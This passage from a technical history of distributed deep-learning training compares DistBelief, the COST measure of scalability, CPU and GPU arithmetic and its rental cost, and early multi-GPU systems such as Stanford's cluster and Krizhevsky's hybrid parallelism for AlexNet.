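| Ordinary SGD, on 8 machines | 1 | Slowest of all |
| One GPU | 1 | Faster than ordinary SGD on 8 machines |
| Downpour SGD | 20 | Much faster than ordinary SGD |
| Downpour SGD with Adagrad | 20 | Slightly faster again |
| Sandblaster L-BFGS | 2,000 | Considerably faster |
| Downpour SGD with Adagrad | 200 | Fastest |

The main result, that the cluster reached the same accuracy in under a tenth of the GPU's time, measures time to accuracy, which is stronger evidence than time per mini-batch. It does not measure cost, and Dean and colleagues said their goal was the best accuracy in the least time, "regardless of resource requirements".

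The paper gives computing resources in replicas rather than machines. If each of the 200 replicas in the fastest run used 8 machines, as the single replica did, the run occupied 1,600 machines plus a parameter server. But the replicas may have been smaller. Sandblaster's 2,000 replicas would have needed 16,000 machines at 8 each, yet Dean and colleagues' chart of training time against machines ends at 6,000, so those replicas can have averaged no more than three machines each. For the fastest run, one machine per replica, or 200 in all, seems a reasonable low estimate.

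If the factor of ten is accurate, 200 machines did in six minutes what the GPU would have done in an hour, using 20 machine-hours. If it took 1,600 machines, they would have used 160 machine-hours. The cluster was therefore cheaper only if an hour on a GPU server cost at least 20 times as much as an hour on an ordinary server, and perhaps 160 times as much.

The factor of ten is somewhat uncertain because Dean and colleagues did not state the accuracy at which they measured it. They plotted how long each method took to label 16% of the test snippets correctly, but the chart's time axis runs from 10 to 80 hours, so the largest ratio it can show is 8 to 1. They may have used a higher accuracy to calculate the factor of ten, or left out the warm start of about 10 hours that the distributed runs shared.

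To account for resources, the same team then plotted the time to 16% accuracy against the number of machines and against the number of cores in use. For any fixed number of machines or cores, Downpour SGD with Adagrad was faster than the other two distributed methods. The charts are useful for choosing among methods on a CPU cluster, but the chart of cores is misleading as a comparison with the GPU because it counts CUDA cores like CPU cores. A card with 500 CUDA cores would appear at the same place on the axis as 500 CPU cores, or about 31 servers with 16 cores each, while the chart of machines counts the same card as one machine.

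### Choosing the baseline

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline improves it as much as a fast cluster does. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, argued that this effect had misled researchers working on large data-processing systems. They compared a program before and after an optimisation that removed unnecessary work. The unoptimised version had far better speedups, although it was slower at every core count.

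A hypothetical program does 10 seconds of useful work and 90 seconds of avoidable work, all of which it can spread across machines, plus 1 second of work that it cannot spread. It takes 101 seconds on one machine and 2 seconds on 100, a speedup of about 50. If a programmer removes the avoidable work, the program takes 11 seconds on one machine and 1.1 seconds on 100. It is faster in both cases, but its speedup has dropped to 10.

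McSherry and colleagues proposed a measure called COST, the "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread", which makes it harder to overstate a system's performance. A system's COST for a given problem is the amount of hardware it needs to beat a competent program running on a single thread (one sequence of instructions running on one core). A system that never beats that program has an unbounded COST.

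"Scalability! But at what COST?" reports tests of published systems for analysing graphs, such as the network of who follows whom on Twitter. One task was to run 20 rounds of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Four well-known systems took between 249 and 857 seconds on 128 cores. A simple program on one thread of a laptop took 300 seconds, or 110 seconds after the researchers reordered the data and loaded it into memory. The paper defines a system's COST as the number of cores it needs to outperform a single thread. In a separate set of timings, Naiad had a COST of 16 cores and GraphLab had a COST of 512, while GraphX's was unbounded because it did not beat the single thread at any number of cores measured.

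For another task, finding which parts of a graph are connected, the systems used a method that is easy to run in parallel but does far more work than necessary. A better method took 15 seconds on one thread, compared with 200 seconds for the fastest system on 128 cores.

McSherry and colleagues' objection also applies to DistBelief's speedup of 12, although they did not examine neural networks. The baseline was DistBelief on one machine, and nobody has published a time for the best possible program on that machine. If such a program had run four times as fast as DistBelief did there, the 81 machines would have been only three times as fast as that program on one machine.

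A factor of four is plausible. Das and colleagues trained a speech network on one CPU server at four times the best speed previously reported for a CPU. Two of their servers outperformed a cluster of 80 in an earlier study. They compared the rate of processing examples, not the time to a given accuracy. Their newer processors, with 28 cores per server, account for part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of a ratio of 40 to 1.

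In the speech experiment, Dean and colleagues chose a more demanding baseline by comparing their cluster with a GPU, a faster kind of machine. Their results allow a rough version of COST, with one GPU in place of one thread. A single replica on 8 machines was slower than the GPU, and 200 replicas were much faster. Matching one GPU on this network therefore required more than 8 CPU servers, at least with ordinary SGD, and fewer than the several hundred or more in the fastest run.

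Later writers sometimes confused the baselines. DistBelief trained a speech network 2.2 times faster on 8 CPU machines than on one CPU machine, but the 8 machines were still slower than a single GPU machine. *Experiments on Parallel Training of Deep Neural Network using Model Averaging* (2015) wrongly reports the 2.2 as a speedup over the GPU machine.

### Paying for a shorter wait

A good reply to all this is that researchers care about when they get an answer. McSherry and colleagues accepted that a system may have a high COST for good reasons, such as staying available when machines fail or working with an organisation's existing software. For neural networks, the main reason was to shorten the wait for results.

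Dean and Vinyals described how the length of an experiment affects research. When an experiment takes minutes or hours, researchers can work interactively. One to four days is tolerable, and researchers make up for the delay by running many experiments in parallel. At one to four weeks, they try only their most valuable ideas and progress stalls. Dean and Vinyals advised against even trying experiments that take longer than a month.

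By this scale, the cat experiment was near the limit even with 1,000 machines. Le and colleagues report that it took three days, but Dean and Vinyals give a week in their own slides, which gives some support to the longer figure.

With DistBelief's speedup of 12 on 81 servers, an experiment that takes ten days on one server would finish in 20 hours. It would use 81 × 20 = 1,620 machine-hours instead of 240. If a machine-hour costs $1, the faster run costs an extra $1,380 and saves about nine days. If the researcher's time costs $500 a day, those nine days are worth $4,500, and the faster run is worth the extra money if waiting would have wasted more than about 31% of that time.

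Someone with plenty of other work may lose much less than that, while someone who needs this experiment's result to choose the next one may lose nearly all of it. A company waiting to release a product may lose more than a salary.

If the researcher has many independent experiments, such as tests of 81 learning rates, running one on each server yields 81 results after ten days. Splitting each experiment over all the servers yields only 12 results in the same time, though the first arrives on the first day. Splitting experiments across an inefficient cluster is therefore worth the money when each experiment depends on the one before, but it is a poor choice when they can all run at once.

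Researchers have accepted lower efficiency to finish training sooner. Feng, Xiang and Zhou (2015), in *Distributed Deep Learning for Question Answering*, used 48 parallel workers at IBM to cut a training run from 138.2 hours to 5.81. The efficiency was about 50%, so the run used about twice the machine time, 279 worker-hours instead of 138. But it finished within a working day instead of taking nearly six days, and the researchers expected a significant gain in productivity.

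Faster training could also require much less additional machine time. In one of Google's own tests on an image network, Dean and Vinyals reported that going from 10 replicas to 50 cut training time from 80.3 hours to 19.6. This increased the total machine time by 22%, from 803 replica-hours to 980.

Training the speech network on one GPU took days. It made sense for a Google team with idle servers to use hundreds of them to shorten that time, and for a university group without a data centre to buy a GPU and wait.

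## How much arithmetic a CPU and a GPU deliver

Coates and colleagues distinguished two ways to get more computing power. "Scaling out" means adding machines, as Google did, and "scaling up" means using processors that each do more arithmetic, such as GPUs. Around 2010, published estimates of a GPU's advantage over a CPU ranged from 2.5 to 1,000 times. The estimates varied partly because of the hardware and partly because some of the CPU programs that researchers chose for comparison used only a small part of the CPU's capacity.

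### Peak arithmetic and utilisation

A chip's peak arithmetic is the number of floating-point operations it could do per second if all its arithmetic units were busy in every clock cycle:

peak = cores × clock rate × operations per core per cycle.

The Intel Core i7-960, a desktop CPU from 2009, has four cores running at 3.2 gigahertz. In each cycle a core can do one multiplication and one addition on each of four numbers, or eight operations, so the peak is 4 × 3.2 × 8 = 102.4 gigaFLOP/s.

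Achieved arithmetic is the number of operations a real program performs per second, and utilisation is achieved arithmetic divided by peak. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel measured 94 gigaFLOP/s on this CPU when it multiplied large matrices, a utilisation of 92%.

A GPU's peak depends on which operations are counted. The Nvidia GTX 280, from 2008, has 240 small cores at 1.3 gigahertz. At one operation per core per cycle, its peak is 311 gigaFLOP/s. But each core can do a multiplication and an addition together, and a separate unit can do another multiplication, which brings the peak to 933 gigaFLOP/s. Lee and colleagues timed the card at 364 gigaFLOP/s on matrix multiplication. That is 39% of the higher peak and 117% of the lower one, so the lower figure is not a true maximum. The GPU did 3.9 times as much arithmetic as the CPU, although its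 utilisation, measured against the higher peak, was less than half the CPU's.

### Why a GPU has a higher peak

The GTX 280 has 1.4 billion transistors, twice as many as the Core i7, but its peak arithmetic rate is about nine times as high. The CPU uses many of its transistors for reordering instructions to avoid delays, predicting which way the program will branch, and keeping recently used data in a large cache (fast memory on the chip), so only a few cores fit.

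In the GTX 280, eight arithmetic units share one unit that fetches instructions. Over four cycles they apply each instruction to 32 numbers. The chip has little cache. When one group of calculations waits for data from memory, the chip switches to another group that is ready. This works well when a program has thousands of similar calculations that can finish in any order. Lee and colleagues found that the GPU was slower than the CPU at sorting and at simulating colliding objects in games, where the calculations depend more on each other.

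### Memory bandwidth and mini-batches

A chip can do a neural network's thousands of similar calculations at full speed only if it gets the numbers from memory fast enough. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move to or from memory per second. The Core i7 had a bandwidth of 32 gigabytes per second, or 8 billion four-byte numbers, so it had to do about 13 operations on each number it fetched to reach its peak arithmetic speed. The GTX 280 had 141 gigabytes per second, or 35 billion numbers, and needed about 26 operations per number.

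When a network processes a single example, the chip does only two operations with each weight it fetches, so memory limits the CPU to 16 gigaFLOP/s (16% of its peak) and the GPU to 70 gigaFLOP/s (8%). A CPU can do better if the weights fit in its cache. With a mini-batch of 128 examples, the chip can fetch each weight once and do 256 operations with it, and memory no longer limits either chip.

The mini-batch turns the multiplication of a matrix by a single list of numbers into the multiplication of two matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, so the work per number grows with n. Training a neural network consists mostly of large, dense matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU better than almost anything else.

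The connection between the server's main memory and the GPU card is much slower than the card's own memory. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) gave an example in which multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving data to and from the card. They therefore kept all the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sent training examples in large, infrequent chunks.

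### Training on one machine

Raina, Madhavan and Ng did this work at Stanford, where Quoc Le helped them assemble their hardware. Ng and Le later worked on the cat experiment, so at least two members of Google's team knew what GPUs could do before the team trained on CPUs.

The Stanford group trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a layer of features from unlabelled data. They compared a GTX 280 with the two-core CPU in the same computer, running a fast mathematical library, and timed how long each took to process a million examples:

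| Parameters | CPU (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speedup | CPU seconds per million parameters | GPU seconds per million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 843 | 65 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 712 | 44 |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 2,539 | 37 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 2,781 | 38 |

Raina and colleagues attributed the higher speedups to the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices. The last two columns suggest that the speedup rose mainly because the CPU became slower per parameter. Between 4.2 million and 45.1 million parameters, the GPU's time per parameter fell by 13%, while the CPU's almost quadrupled. If the CPU's time per parameter had stayed the same, the speedup for the largest network would have been about 19 instead of 73.

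For networks with unshared local weights, the design Google later used for images, the speedup was only about 10, because each patch of the image has its own small weight matrix and a GPU handles many small multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. Even so, the group could train a network of 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks, at a time when published networks of this kind had fewer than 4 million.

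Other researchers used GPUs for convolutional networks. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues reported a fourfold speedup over a CPU in 2006. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss research institute IDSIA reported a 60-fold speedup in 2011. Their networks won four image-recognition competitions between May 2011 and September 2012.

Krizhevsky and colleagues then trained AlexNet on ImageNet-1k with two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold for playing video games. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. Training took five to six days, and those figures are enough to estimate utilisation:

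- A forward pass takes about 1.43 billion operations per image, and forward and backward passes together take about three times that, or 4.3 billion.
- About 90 passes through 1.2 million images make 108 million image presentations, or 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in total.
- Spread over five to six days, this comes to between 0.9 and 1.1 teraFLOP/s.
- The two cards had a combined peak of 3.16 teraFLOP/s, so utilisation was between 28% and 34%.

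The CPUs in Microsoft's Project Adam servers could do 16 operations per core per cycle. Each server had 16 cores running at 1.8 gigahertz, so its theoretical peak was 461 gigaFLOP/s. The two gaming cards sustained about twice that rate.

### The dispute over hundredfold speedups

Lee and colleagues at Intel doubted that GPUs were really 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs, as many papers of the time reported. They took 14 programs that had plenty of parallel work, tuned each one for both the Core i7-960 and the GTX 280, and found that the GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. Some of their results were far below earlier claims:

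| Program | Earlier speedup claimed | Speedup after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating fluid flow | 114 | 5 |
| Pricing options by random simulation | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices (mostly zeros) | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40 | 3 |

The two main reasons they gave were that many authors had compared carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, and that some had compared a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU.

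Intel makes CPUs, so it had an obvious interest in this result. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, a blogger, mrb, objected that Intel had tested a recent CPU against a two-year-old GPU that was already obsolete. This is a fair criticism of the 2.5 figure, but an old GPU can't explain a drop from 114 to 5. Intel's team also favoured the GPU in one respect, by leaving out the time needed to move data to the card. Some sceptics worked outside Intel. Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech tuned three scientific computations, some with irregular memory access, and offered a "wet blanket" in *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010).

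Intel's results for matrix multiplication and convolution are more relevant to neural networks than its average. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast as the CPU at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, far below the 73 times that Raina and colleagues reported with the same model of GPU. Part of the difference is that the Stanford CPU had two cores and Intel's had four. Stanford's CPU program also made poor use of both cores. On the two smaller networks, using the second core cut the running time by only 12% and 18%.

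Google had its own evidence about CPU programs. Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (2011), tuned a speech recognition network much like the one that Google trained with DistBelief. They measured how long it took to process one second of speech:

| Version | Seconds |
|---|---|
| CPU, simple program | 3.89 |
| CPU, reorganised loops | 3.09 |
| CPU, four numbers per instruction | 1.36 |
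| CPU, 8-bit whole numbers | 0.47 |
| CPU, 8-bit, in batches of 8 | 0.36 |
| GPU, no batching | 0.49 |
| GPU, in batches of 8 | 0.066 |
| GPU, in batches of 128 | 0.020 |

The GPU's measured speedup depended heavily on the CPU program and the batch size. With batches of 128, the GPU was 195 times as fast as the simple CPU program, 68 times as fast as the best version with ordinary floating-point numbers, and 18 times as fast as the best version overall. With batches of 8 on both chips, it was about 5 times as fast.

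Vanhoucke and colleagues measured how fast a trained network runs, not how fast it trains. They thought the techniques would carry over to training, but did not test this. They accepted that GPUs had "a very large advantage" when a program can process data in big batches, as it can in training. They argued for CPUs because GPUs were still rare in data centres, owing to cost, unreliable parts and the difficulty of programming them. If tuning could make each CPU several times faster, a large cluster of CPUs might do as well.

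### How much of the CPU training software used

Neither Intel nor Google measured how well ordinary training software used a CPU. A group at Stanford led by Stefan Hadjis did so a few years later with Caffe, then the most popular program for training convolutional networks. Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues (2015), in *Caffe con Troll*, rebuilt the inside of Caffe and made CPU training 4.5 times as fast, with the same results. Hadjis, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Omnivore*, extended the work to clusters and measured utilisation on rented Amazon servers. They timed AlexNet's convolutional layers, which account for 95% of its arithmetic:

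| Processors | Peak, as they counted it (gigaFLOP/s) | Caffe | Omnivore | Matrix multiplication alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU | 742 | 18% | 56% | 81% |
| Two CPUs | 1,670 | 8% | 40% | 71% |
| One GPU | 1,229 | 53% | 54% | 99% |
| Two GPUs | 2,458 | 26% | 52% | 99% |

Caffe ran at about 134 gigaFLOP/s on both one CPU (18% of peak) and two CPUs (8% of peak), so adding the second CPU did not increase its speed.

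The cause was that Caffe processed images one at a time on both GPUs and CPUs, although this made sense only on a GPU. Caffe computes a convolution by copying every window of the image into its own row or column of a large matrix, then multiplying this matrix by the weights. Because the windows overlap, each pixel appears many times. With 5 by 5 windows that move one pixel at a time, the matrix is about 25 times the size of the original data. A GPU of the time didn't have enough memory to do this for 256 images at once, but a CPU had plenty.

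A single image produces a thin matrix, which uses a CPU's cache poorly. In the 2015 tests, multiplying one image's matrix on eight cores took four times as long as on a single core. Caffe also did the copying on one core while the others sat idle. On an eight-core server, a training step on 256 images took about 16 seconds. Combining the images into one large multiplication saved about 2 seconds, and spreading the copying and other work over all the cores saved about 10 more, leaving about 4 seconds.

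On one CPU, Omnivore completed a full training step 3.9 times as fast as Caffe or Google's newer system, TensorFlow. On one GPU, all three were about equally fast. The GPU was seven times as fast as the CPU with Caffe, but only 1.8 times as fast with Omnivore, so about three-quarters of the GPU's apparent advantage with Caffe came from Caffe's slower CPU code.

Hadjis and colleagues concluded in 2016 that training speed was proportional to a chip's peak arithmetic, whether it was a CPU or a GPU. This conclusion depends on how they counted the peaks. For the CPU, they counted a multiplication and an addition done together as two operations. For the GPU, they multiplied 1,536 cores by 800 megahertz, which counts only one operation per core per cycle, although these cores could also do a multiplication and an addition together. Counting both chips the same way doubles the GPU's peak to about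 2,460 gigaFLOP/s and halves its utilisation to about 27%. It also lowers the surprising 99% for matrix multiplication to about 50%. By this count, good software used more of the CPU's peak than of the GPU's, and the GPU was faster because its peak was over three times as high. The count doesn't affect the timings or the cost comparisons based on them.

### What the arithmetic cost to rent

If two servers do the same training run, then

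cost of CPU run / cost of GPU run = (CPU price per hour / GPU price per hour) × (GPU speed / CPU speed).

Both Stanford papers made this comparison with Amazon's prices, using a server with one CPU and another with one GPU:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU server, per hour | $0.68 | $0.84 |
| GPU server, per hour | $0.47 | $0.65 |
| GPU speed relative to CPU | 1.86 | about 1.75 |
| Cost of CPU run relative to GPU run | 2.6 | 2.1 |

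(The last row shows the published ratios. The rounded prices and speeds above it give 2.7 and 2.3.) In 2015, unmodified Caffe on the same CPU server ran at 12% of the GPU's speed. With that software, the CPU run would have cost about 12 times as much as the GPU run.

The CPU server was slower and also cost more per hour, which reflects Amazon's pricing more than the cost of making the chips. Amazon's GPU was an old model, a fraction as fast as the best cards, and Amazon rented it out cheaply. Between the two papers, the GPU server's price rose faster than the CPU server's, which accounts for more than half of the fall from 2.6 to 2.1. If Amazon had charged about $1.40 an hour for the GPU server in 2016, the two runs would have cost the same.

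The 2016 paper also compared two clusters of nine servers each. The GPU cluster had 36 GPUs, four per server, and a network ten times as fast as the CPU cluster's. It cost $23.40 an hour, and the CPU cluster cost $7.56. A training step took 6 seconds on the GPU cluster and 34 seconds on the CPU cluster, so each step cost 3.9 cents and 7.1 cents respectively. The GPU cluster was therefore 1.8 times as cost-effective per step. It was 5.6 times as fast per step but only 5 times as fast at reaching a given accuracy, which reduced its cost advantage to about 1.6 times.

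GPU servers also contain CPUs, which can speed up training. When the researchers gave a quarter of each mini-batch to the CPU in a GPU server and the rest to one GPU, training was 18% faster than on that GPU alone, for the same rent.

### Matrix units and low precision

In 2016 Hadjis and colleagues put the peak of a fast Intel CPU at 1.4 teraFLOP/s, a fifth of the 7 teraFLOP/s of Nvidia's Titan X GPU. The gap has grown since then, although they thought CPUs might soon catch up with GPUs for training because the number of values a CPU core could process per instruction had doubled with each recent generation.

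The main reason is that Nvidia began adding matrix units to its GPUs in 2017. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers in a single instruction, so the chip spends less of its area and power on fetching instructions and moving data. These units also work on numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of the usual 32. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more fit on a chip, and the same memory bandwidth carries more numbers. Google's 8-bit speech network, which recognised speech as accurately as the 32-bit version, was an early sign that shorter numbers could work.

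Nvidia rates its B200, a GPU that data centres were installing in 2025, at about 2,250 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 30 times its rate in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Intel has put matrix units in its server CPUs too, since 2023, and each core can do 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle. For the 128-core Xeon 6980P, at its base speed of 2 gigahertz, that gives

128 × 2 billion × 1,024 = 262 teraFLOP/s.

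The GPU's peak 16-bit throughput is therefore eight to nine times the CPU's, and its memory bandwidth is greater by a similar factor. At equal utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic would be cheaper on the CPU only if a GPU hour cost more than about nine times as much as a CPU hour.

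## Networks of GPUs, from two cards to hundreds

A single GPU could train a network faster than several CPU servers, but its memory could not hold a billion-parameter network and its gradients, so training at that size required connecting multiple GPUs. Connecting GPUs was harder than connecting CPU servers because a faster processor spends more of its time waiting for data.

### The communication bottleneck

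Coates and colleagues give the example of a network with 250 million parameters. Sending one copy of the parameters between machines takes 8 seconds over 1-gigabit Ethernet or 0.14 seconds over InfiniBand, while a GPU computes the gradient in milliseconds per image.

Suppose the gradient took 5 milliseconds per image, with mini-batches of 96 images, and each GPU had to send a full copy of its gradient after every mini-batch. The table compares this GPU with a processor a tenth as fast:

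| Processor | Connection | Computing (seconds) | Copying (seconds) | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Ethernet | 4.8 | 8 | 38% |
| GPU | Ethernet | 0.48 | 8 | 6% |
| Slow | InfiniBand | 4.8 | 0.14 | 97% |
| GPU | InfiniBand | 0.48 | 0.14 | 77% |

The GPU is ten times as fast as the CPU, but over Ethernet it only shortens each step from 12.8 seconds to 8.5, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. Over InfiniBand, it makes training about eight times as fast. DistBelief spread the parameters across Google's thousand servers, which had a thousand network connections between them, while a group with three servers had to send the same data through three.

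Model parallelism moves less data but more often, so even short delays add up. Coates and colleagues found it worked well inside one server, where the GPUs share a fast internal connection, but was too inefficient over Ethernet. AlexNet's two cards had shared a server in this way. But the group thought a server could take only four GPUs, or perhaps eight, before they overloaded its power supply, cooling and CPUs. Larger systems needed a fast network between servers, and InfiniBand delivered small messages within microseconds.

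### The Stanford cluster

The cluster had 16 servers, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 cards, for a total of 64 GPUs and 256 gigabytes of GPU memory. Its software ran a separate process for each GPU and used MPI (Message Passing Interface), the standard way for programs on a supercomputer to exchange data. This version of MPI could send data from one GPU's memory to another's, even in a different server.

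Coates and colleagues used only model parallelism. All the GPUs worked on the same mini-batch of 96 images, and each weight stayed on one GPU throughout training. The system therefore needed no parameter server and produced no stale gradients.

The network closely followed Google's autoencoder, with three stacks of layers that the group trained one after another. Stanford saved memory by using the same weights to encode and decode an image, where Google had used two separate sets. The group trained with momentum, which smooths the steps by keeping a running total of past gradients, so each parameter needed three stored values, or 12 bytes. Their largest network had 11.2 billion parameters, so training all its stacks together would take 134 gigabytes. Separate decoding weights would have doubled that to 269 gigabytes, more than the whole cluster had.

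### Turning sparse connections into dense ones

Google's design was hard to run efficiently on a GPU. Each neuron received input from only a small window of the image, so the full matrix of connections was mostly zeros. Fast routines for dense matrices would mostly multiply by zero, and general routines for sparse matrices are much slower. The group's first program for this operation ran at 300 gigaFLOP/s, on a card that reached 1,080 gigaFLOP/s with dense matrices.

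They solved the problem by changing the network slightly. They grouped the neurons into blocks that each shared one window, though each neuron kept its own weights. In their 1.8-billion-parameter network, a block had 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 neurons, and the windows of neighbouring blocks were 4 pixels apart. A first-layer window of 20 by 20 pixels in three colours has 1,200 values, so computing a block's output for a mini-batch of 96 images takes one dense multiplication of a 128 × 1,200 matrix of weights by a 1,200 × 96 matrix of pixel values.

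The gain comes from using each number many times after fetching it from memory. A neuron with its own window needs 230,400 operations on 116,400 numbers, or about two operations per number. A block of 128 neurons sharing one window needs 29.5 million operations on 268,800 numbers, or about 110 per number.

With blocks, the GTX 680 ran at 885 gigaFLOP/s when computing the neurons' outputs, at 808 for the reverse multiplication that reconstructs the image, and at 702 for the gradients of the weights. These are 65% to 82% of the card's speed on dense matrices. Using blocks also made the network coarser, because the group had to move the windows in larger steps to keep the number of neurons the same.

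### Sharing an image among GPUs

The group divided each image among a grid of GPUs, much as DistBelief had divided images among servers. On a two-by-two grid, each GPU holds 100 by 100 pixels of a 200 by 200 image. Windows 20 pixels wide, spaced 4 pixels apart, have 46 positions along each side of the image. Each GPU handles 23 of them, and also needs its neighbours' pixels because its windows reach 8 pixels into their parts.

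Writing code for every such exchange would have been tedious and error-prone, so Coates and colleagues built what they called a distributed array. The code for each GPU specifies which region of the array that GPU will fill and which region it will need to read. Where the region one GPU fills overlaps the region another needs, the software sends the overlapping values to the second GPU. The arithmetic code can then read all its inputs from local memory, as if there were only one GPU. When two GPUs write to the same place in the backward pass, the software adds their values.

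The first layer shows how little data this moves. Each GPU needs a square of 108 by 108 pixels and already has 100 by 100, so for a mini-batch it receives

(108² − 100²) × 3 colours × 96 images × 4 bytes = 1.9 megabytes.

If the four GPUs were in separate servers, this would take about 0.3 milliseconds over InfiniBand and 15 over Ethernet. At 885 gigaFLOP/s, the GPU needs about 18 milliseconds to compute its share of the layer's outputs, so with Ethernet it would spend nearly half its time waiting. Data parallelism would have been far worse, because the layer has about 325 million weights, and sending their gradients means moving 1.3 gigabytes at every step.

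Dividing the image further reduces the arithmetic per GPU much faster than the traffic. On an eight-by-eight grid, each GPU does about a sixteenth as much arithmetic as on a two-by-two grid, but a GPU in the middle still needs about 975 pixels per image from its neighbours, compared with 1,664 on the two-by-two grid.

### What the cluster achieved

Coates and colleagues timed networks of 185 million to 11.2 billion parameters on 1 to 64 GPUs. Extra GPUs sped up the small networks only a little and the largest ones much more. The speedups for the largest networks are partly estimates, because a network with 11.2 billion parameters could not fit on one GPU, so the group adjusted for the number of parameters to compare them with a single GPU.

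Their main result was that they could train networks as large as Google's in a couple of days on three machines with a total of 12 GPUs. That is about 144 machine-hours. The equipment cost around $20,000, according to The Register (2013). The network they trained to reproduce Google's findings had 1.8 billion parameters.

The 11.2-billion-parameter network took all 16 machines and roughly three days. The published timings bear this out. One step on 96 images took just under 0.6 seconds for the third stack, and the training set had 10 million images:

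10,000,000 / 96 × 0.6 seconds = 62,500 seconds, or 17.4 hours per epoch.

The second and third stacks each needed two epochs, and the first trained very quickly. If the second stack ran at the same speed as the third, those four epochs took 17.4 hours each, or 69 hours (2.9 days) in total.

The group then looked for neurons that responded to faces, bodies and cats, as Google had done. They used a slightly different set of test images but weighted the scores to make them comparable. Guessing would score about 65% in every case.

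| Best neuron for | Google, 1 billion parameters | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | about 77% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | about 75% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The smaller Stanford network did better than Google's on faces and bodies and slightly worse on cats, so the cheaper hardware had not produced a poorer network. Coates and colleagues had also made large networks much cheaper to train, but their larger network, with six times as many parameters, did worse than the smaller one on all three tests. This surprised them, and tuning improved the numbers only slightly. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

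### Two objections

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, objected at the time that the supervised algorithms people found useful were harder to parallelise. The Stanford network learned without labels, and its neurons connected only to nearby neurons, so it could easily be divided by image region. AlexNet, then the most successful supervised network, ended in fully connected layers, which create far more traffic between devices.

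Early attempts to train AlexNet on more GPUs supported LeCun's view. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, reviewed two from 2013. One group achieved a speedup of 2.2 on four GPUs. Another used asynchronous training, as DistBelief did, and achieved a speedup of 3.2 on eight, but its network misclassified 45% of images, a significant loss of accuracy.

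Chilimbi and colleagues at Microsoft raised the other objection. They argued that training a large network to high accuracy takes many passes over a lot of data, which is too slow without data parallelism, and the Stanford system had none. They also thought it would be hard to add to a GPU system, because with a parameter server the GPUs would either stall constantly while waiting for updates or update so rarely that the replicas drifted apart and training failed.

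Microsoft had built a rival system from CPU servers, but Stanford's own timings support the first part of this argument. AlexNet needed about 90 epochs, which at 17.4 hours per epoch over 10 million images would have occupied the whole Stanford cluster for 65 days. The second part depended on limits in the software and networks of the time, which researchers overcame within about three years.

### Splitting each layer the way that suits it

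Krizhevsky, who had moved to Google, answered LeCun's objection with AlexNet itself. He observed that its two kinds of layer have opposite needs:

| | Share of arithmetic | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 90–95% | about 5% |
| Fully connected layers | 5–10% | about 95% |

Data parallelism is therefore cheap for convolutional layers, which have few gradients to send, while model parallelism suits fully connected layers, which have many parameters but few neurons. AlexNet's 60 million parameters occupy 240 megabytes, but the convolutional share is only about 12. Earlier groups had used the same form of parallelism in every layer. Krizhevsky switched between the two within each step. On eight GPUs, it works like this:

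1. Each GPU runs its own 128 images through the convolutional layers.
2. One GPU sends the results to the other seven. All eight then process those 128 images through the fully connected layers, with each GPU holding an eighth of the neurons. Meanwhile, the next GPU sends its results.
3. After eight turns, each GPU has the error terms for its own images and carries them back through the convolutional layers.
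4. The GPUs add up their gradients for the convolutional weights.

Most of the sending happens while the GPUs are computing, so it costs little time. Krizhevsky also updated the fully connected weights after each turn, which kept their mini-batches at 128 images while those of the convolutional layers grew to 1,024. On ImageNet-1k, he measured:

| GPUs | Hours for 90 epochs | Speedup | Efficiency | Wrong first answers |
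|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1 | 100% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 50.9 | 1.93 | 96% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 26.8 | 3.66 | 92% | 42.4% |
| 8 | 15.9 | 6.16 | 77% | 42.9% |

Supervised training could therefore run well on eight GPUs, with a small loss of accuracy. The fully connected layers were still a weak point. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each GPU took 2.1 microseconds per image to compute its share but 2.7 to receive the inputs. All eight cards were in one server, so this result did not show that the method would work over a network.

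Ng, Coates and Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher who had worked on the Stanford system, took the approach to the Chinese company Baidu. The Next Platform reported that their speech recognition team went from four GPUs per training run to eight and then sixteen. Catanzaro said they sustained 45% to 50% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed on eight to sixteen GPUs. To reach that speed, they had to write their own version of the operation that adds up gradients across GPUs.

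### Adding up gradients faster

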